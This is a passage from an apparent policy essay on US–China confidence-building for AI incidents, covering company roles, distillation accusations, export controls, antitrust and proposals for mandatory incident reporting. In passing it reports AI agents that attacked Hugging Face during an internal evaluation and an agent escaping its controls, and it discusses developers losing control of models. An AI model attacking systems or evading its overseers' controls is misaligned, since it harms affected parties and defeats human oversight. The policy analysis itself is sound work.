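Talks before a crisis can help each side estimate m. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese assurance about testing, but can tell from a long conversation whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about a risk. That would help them judge whether China could detect a malfunction. They would learn much less about a, which depends on honesty under pressure. Washington and Beijing have already failed to agree on whom to believe about intentions. In 2015 they promised not to support hacking intended to give their companies a commercial advantage, but Kimmel notes that neither trusted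 the other to judge intent.

### Objections to giving companies a role

Companies that offer to help with security usually want something for themselves too. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and said that developers would need a narrow waiver from antitrust (competition) law for some safety conversations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption.

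Companies do have a commercial motive, but a company may still be the only party with the logs. Governments can use the facts it provides without letting it decide which incidents count. A commercial motive can even be useful. Satellite operators, for example, share data because they want to avoid losing their satellites.

The same companies might also shape the rules to suit large companies. The Trump administration called their exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main body for sharing safety information, gives some reason for concern. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, but SpaceXAI and the start-ups do not. A government that treated the Forum as representing the whole industry would hear only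 from large companies.

How much a rule favours established companies depends on what it requires. A start-up can make a telephone call within 24 hours of an incident, but it might not be able to afford a team of specialists to document the safety of every model. A reporting duty that starts with a short notice therefore protects established companies from competition much less than compulsory testing before release does.

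Another danger is that governments will use companies to avoid blame. If OpenAI had signed an agreement with China, the US government could respond to a Chinese complaint by referring China to OpenAI. The US Treasury Secretary has already blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack. Blaming a company at home does not harm a CBM as long as the government is still obliged to warn the other state. The Outer Space Treaty works roughly this way, so the United States had to answer China's complaint about SpaceX's satellites. The danger is greatest when a company's promise replaces the government's, which an agreement can rule out in one sentence.

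Companies also fear that sharing information will expose their secrets. Even a short warning about an unreleased model reveals that the model exists. That fear is less convincing since OpenAI and Anthropic published scores for unreleased models in late 2026, but a full set of logs could reveal much more. Managed access, which chemical plants already use, would help. So would sharing only the kinds of data that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested American developers exchange about people who copy their models, such as suspicious accounts, network addresses and hashed prompts.

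A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt will calculate the same code, so they can discover the match without showing each other the prompt. The method fails if one word is changed, because the code will then be different.

A company may also not last as long as its promises. Blackwater changed its name twice and its owner once within five years of the Nisour Square killings. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 and planned to destroy its satellites until new owners bought them. The AI developer xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX. A new owner could drop a developer's policy while keeping its models.

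A new president inherits the country's treaties, although the official AI talks of 2024 did not continue after a change of president. The buyer of a bankrupt company's models, however, may inherit none of its voluntary promises. A law could solve this by placing the reporting duty on whoever runs a model above a certain capability, so that the duty passes to the buyer along with the model.

### What each government can demand of its companies

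China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and lawyers disagree about how much the agencies can demand. The secrecy matters more to a foreigner than the exact limits, because an American developer could not find out whether its Chinese contact had received or refused a request.

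That is a serious problem for private exchanges between engineers, but a small one for a warning that the US government wants the Chinese government to read. The law is therefore a much stronger objection to Chinese developers acting as intermediaries than to their acting as implementers.

Beijing also has strong routine powers over developers. Companies must register their generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and developers of large language models must pass a security assessment. According to Asia Society, Chinese military groups follow commercial AI breakthroughs and connect them with military users. Chinese regulators could probably require companies to report incidents without much resistance.

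American developers are less separate from their government than Americans may think. Since April 2024, the Energy Department and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the result as effectively a secret licensing system. Asia Society warns that such cooperation strengthens Beijing's belief that American labs are becoming part of the national security state.

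The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 complicates that belief. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

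A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to fight its own defence ministry in court. The case is good evidence that an American company can publicly refuse its government, which should make its statements a little more believable abroad. But it also showed other companies that refusing can hurt them. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards, so the armed forces still had a frontier model.

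Anthropic is not neutral towards China, despite its quarrel with the Pentagon. Lim and Kok report Amodei's view that everyone, not only Americans, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. A Chinese official reading an incident report from Anthropic would keep that in mind.

### The copying accusations

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the AI talks in New York, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly used distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI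 models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reports. The White House had made a similar accusation in April (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

China called the September accusation groundless. The agencies gave details that the accused companies could answer, including which American model each had targeted and how it had disguised its requests (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). But much of the evidence presumably came from American developers, who compete with those companies.

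The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. Under the general rules of state responsibility, awareness alone would not make the copying China's own act.

At least four of the six companies had signed safety commitments, in Seoul or in the Chinese pledge of December 2024. The commitments evidently did little to persuade Washington to trust the companies. An American developer would also hesitate to tell DeepSeek's engineers how an agent had escaped its controls if it believed DeepSeek was using false accounts to copy that agent.

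On the other hand, copying makes warnings more useful. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without reliably acquiring its safeguards. If a Chinese developer has copied an American model's hacking skills, it may soon face the same kind of incident. Neither side could easily discuss this in public, since asking for a warning would look like an admission of copying.

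Beijing has complaints too. Shortly before the talks, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV argued that Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, and subject them to third-party audits, before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this demand, since it has restricted American models while exempting Chinese open ones. That view is too generous because the American rules are secret, so Chinese officials cannot tell how strictly they bind anyone.

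### Legal limits on American companies

An American executive who negotiated with the Chinese government about AI incidents could in theory break the Logan Act of 1799. It bars US citizens from dealing with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The maximum prison sentence is three years. In practice the risk is tiny, because prosecutors have charged only two people, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither.

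A factual warning would hardly meet the Act's definition of the offence. The Act also lets citizens ask a foreign government for redress of an injury that it or its subjects caused them, so an American developer could complain to the Chinese government about a Chinese attack. A company that wanted to negotiate rules should get the State Department's permission first.

Export controls are a more practical obstacle. They cover technical information as well as goods, and telling a foreign engineer something controlled can count as an export, even in California. The government used these controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, for 18 days. Published information is generally exempt, and the controls are unlikely to restrict sharing a list of computer addresses. They might restrict explaining how an agent broke into a system, because the explanation could include an unpublished method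 of attack.

In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, dealt with part of this problem. It changed its controls on intrusion software to exempt technology exchanged in response to a cyber incident. The United States is a member, but China is not. The US government could issue a similar written permission for AI incidents, listing what a developer may say in the first hours.

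Competition law causes the most difficulty because it affects what American developers may tell one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that limit output, and examine most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. Safety is a weak defence under either test. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

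An agreement to slow down AI development looks much more like a limit on output than an exchange of incident reports does. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that a waiver would be necessary. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would not wait for one, and the next day another OpenAI executive said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are false.

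Fear of such cases affects ordinary cooperation too. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that, because of competition law, its members had discussed only how to identify distillation, not how to counter it. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly.

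In July, one senator and one representative from each party introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. It follows a 2015 law that exempted the sharing of cybersecurity information. The bill would let companies exchange information about six kinds of risk, including losing the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. If challenged, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to delay a model.

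Just Security's article supports the bill, and its writers helped develop the proposal. Other specialists are less sure that Congress needs to act. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

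The simplest solution for a confidence-building measure is for each developer to report separately to its own government. The developers would be acting under a legal duty and would not have to agree on anything with each other. In their complaint, the consumers stress that no agency had compelled the alleged slowdown, so even they seem to accept that compulsion would matter.

### How the five forms would work for AI

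Letting developers become parties would let a rival state complain to them directly. Before the September talks, the US side reportedly suggested that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress called this insufficient after the summer's incidents. The labs would face competition law, export controls and China's intelligence law at once, and neither government would have promised anything.

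A narrower contract might work. Developers in both countries could agree to keep a technical contact on duty and to use what they learned from each other only to contain an incident, much as satellite operators restrict the use of each other's data. Both governments would have to approve the contract first.

Supporters' pledges are easy to obtain, and they can spread shared definitions before governments are ready to negotiate. But they do little in a crisis. In the hypothetical bank case, an unverified pledge would hardly affect whether a Chinese official believed an American company.

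Developers could start advising governments immediately. Kimmel thinks governments should use developers' expertise but make the decisions themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts from government agencies, which would reduce the companies' influence. After an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, though, the agency experts would have to ask OpenAI what happened. The Center for American Progress proposes that American officials brief the Chinese on that attack and answer questions. OpenAI's engineers could prepare the briefing, and Hugging Face's could point out any omissions.

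Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control rather than only advise. Their argument doesn't depend on the researchers coming from companies. Academic and government scientists would have fewer commercial conflicts of interest but would know less about unreleased models.

Developers would make poor intermediaries because, as the Red Cross case shows, intermediaries need to be neutral. Independent evaluators would be better. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack showed that outsiders can use a developer's logs to reconstruct what its agents did and why. A rival government would have more reason to believe METR's explanation than OpenAI's.

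China would still have doubts about METR, which is American and needs developers' permission to see their records. An American court could also order METR to hand over its notes. China has no close equivalent. CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety association, does not test models itself, although several of its member institutions do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US export blacklist.

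The two governments could each accept an evaluator from their own country and let the pair compare methods and findings. Each evaluator would need legal protection for what it learned. Fujimoto and Benz point out that missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat, but nobody can yet measure whether an AI model will behave safely. After an incident, an evaluator can explain what the records contain, but it cannot guarantee that the incident won't happen again.

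Developers would become implementers if their governments required them to report incidents. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, bases a detailed proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes down why it does not threaten national security. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws.
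2. Any event that weakens one of these claims counts as an incident, even if nobody has suffered harm.
3. The developer tells a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident.
4. The agency coordinates emergency measures, investigates the cause and can require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

This definition avoids a weakness that Gomez and Machado found in existing rules. If developers have to confirm harm before they report, a warning about a stolen model will usually come too late. Gomez and Machado propose escalating some events immediately, including the theft of a model and a developer's loss of control over a model.

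Both proposals have gaps. Ortega's covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Gomez and Machado's excludes military uses, so it would miss an episode like the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship. Ortega works for Apollo Research, an evaluator that might gain business from new reporting rules. Governments need not reject the proposal for that reason, but they should ask people without such an interest to review it.

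A government might also misuse the reports. An incident can reveal an unknown flaw in widely used software, and an agency that hacks foreign networks would be tempted to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The NSA both attacks and defends networks, so it would be a poor choice to receive the first report. A civilian agency would be safer if the law limited what it could pass on.

Mandatory reporting also needs a way to catch developers that fail to report incidents. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Auditors there could compare a sample of a developer's internal logs with the incidents it has reported, and a federal law could extend the practice to every American developer. If Washington shared a summary of the results with Beijing, it would also partly meet CCTV's demand for third-party audits.
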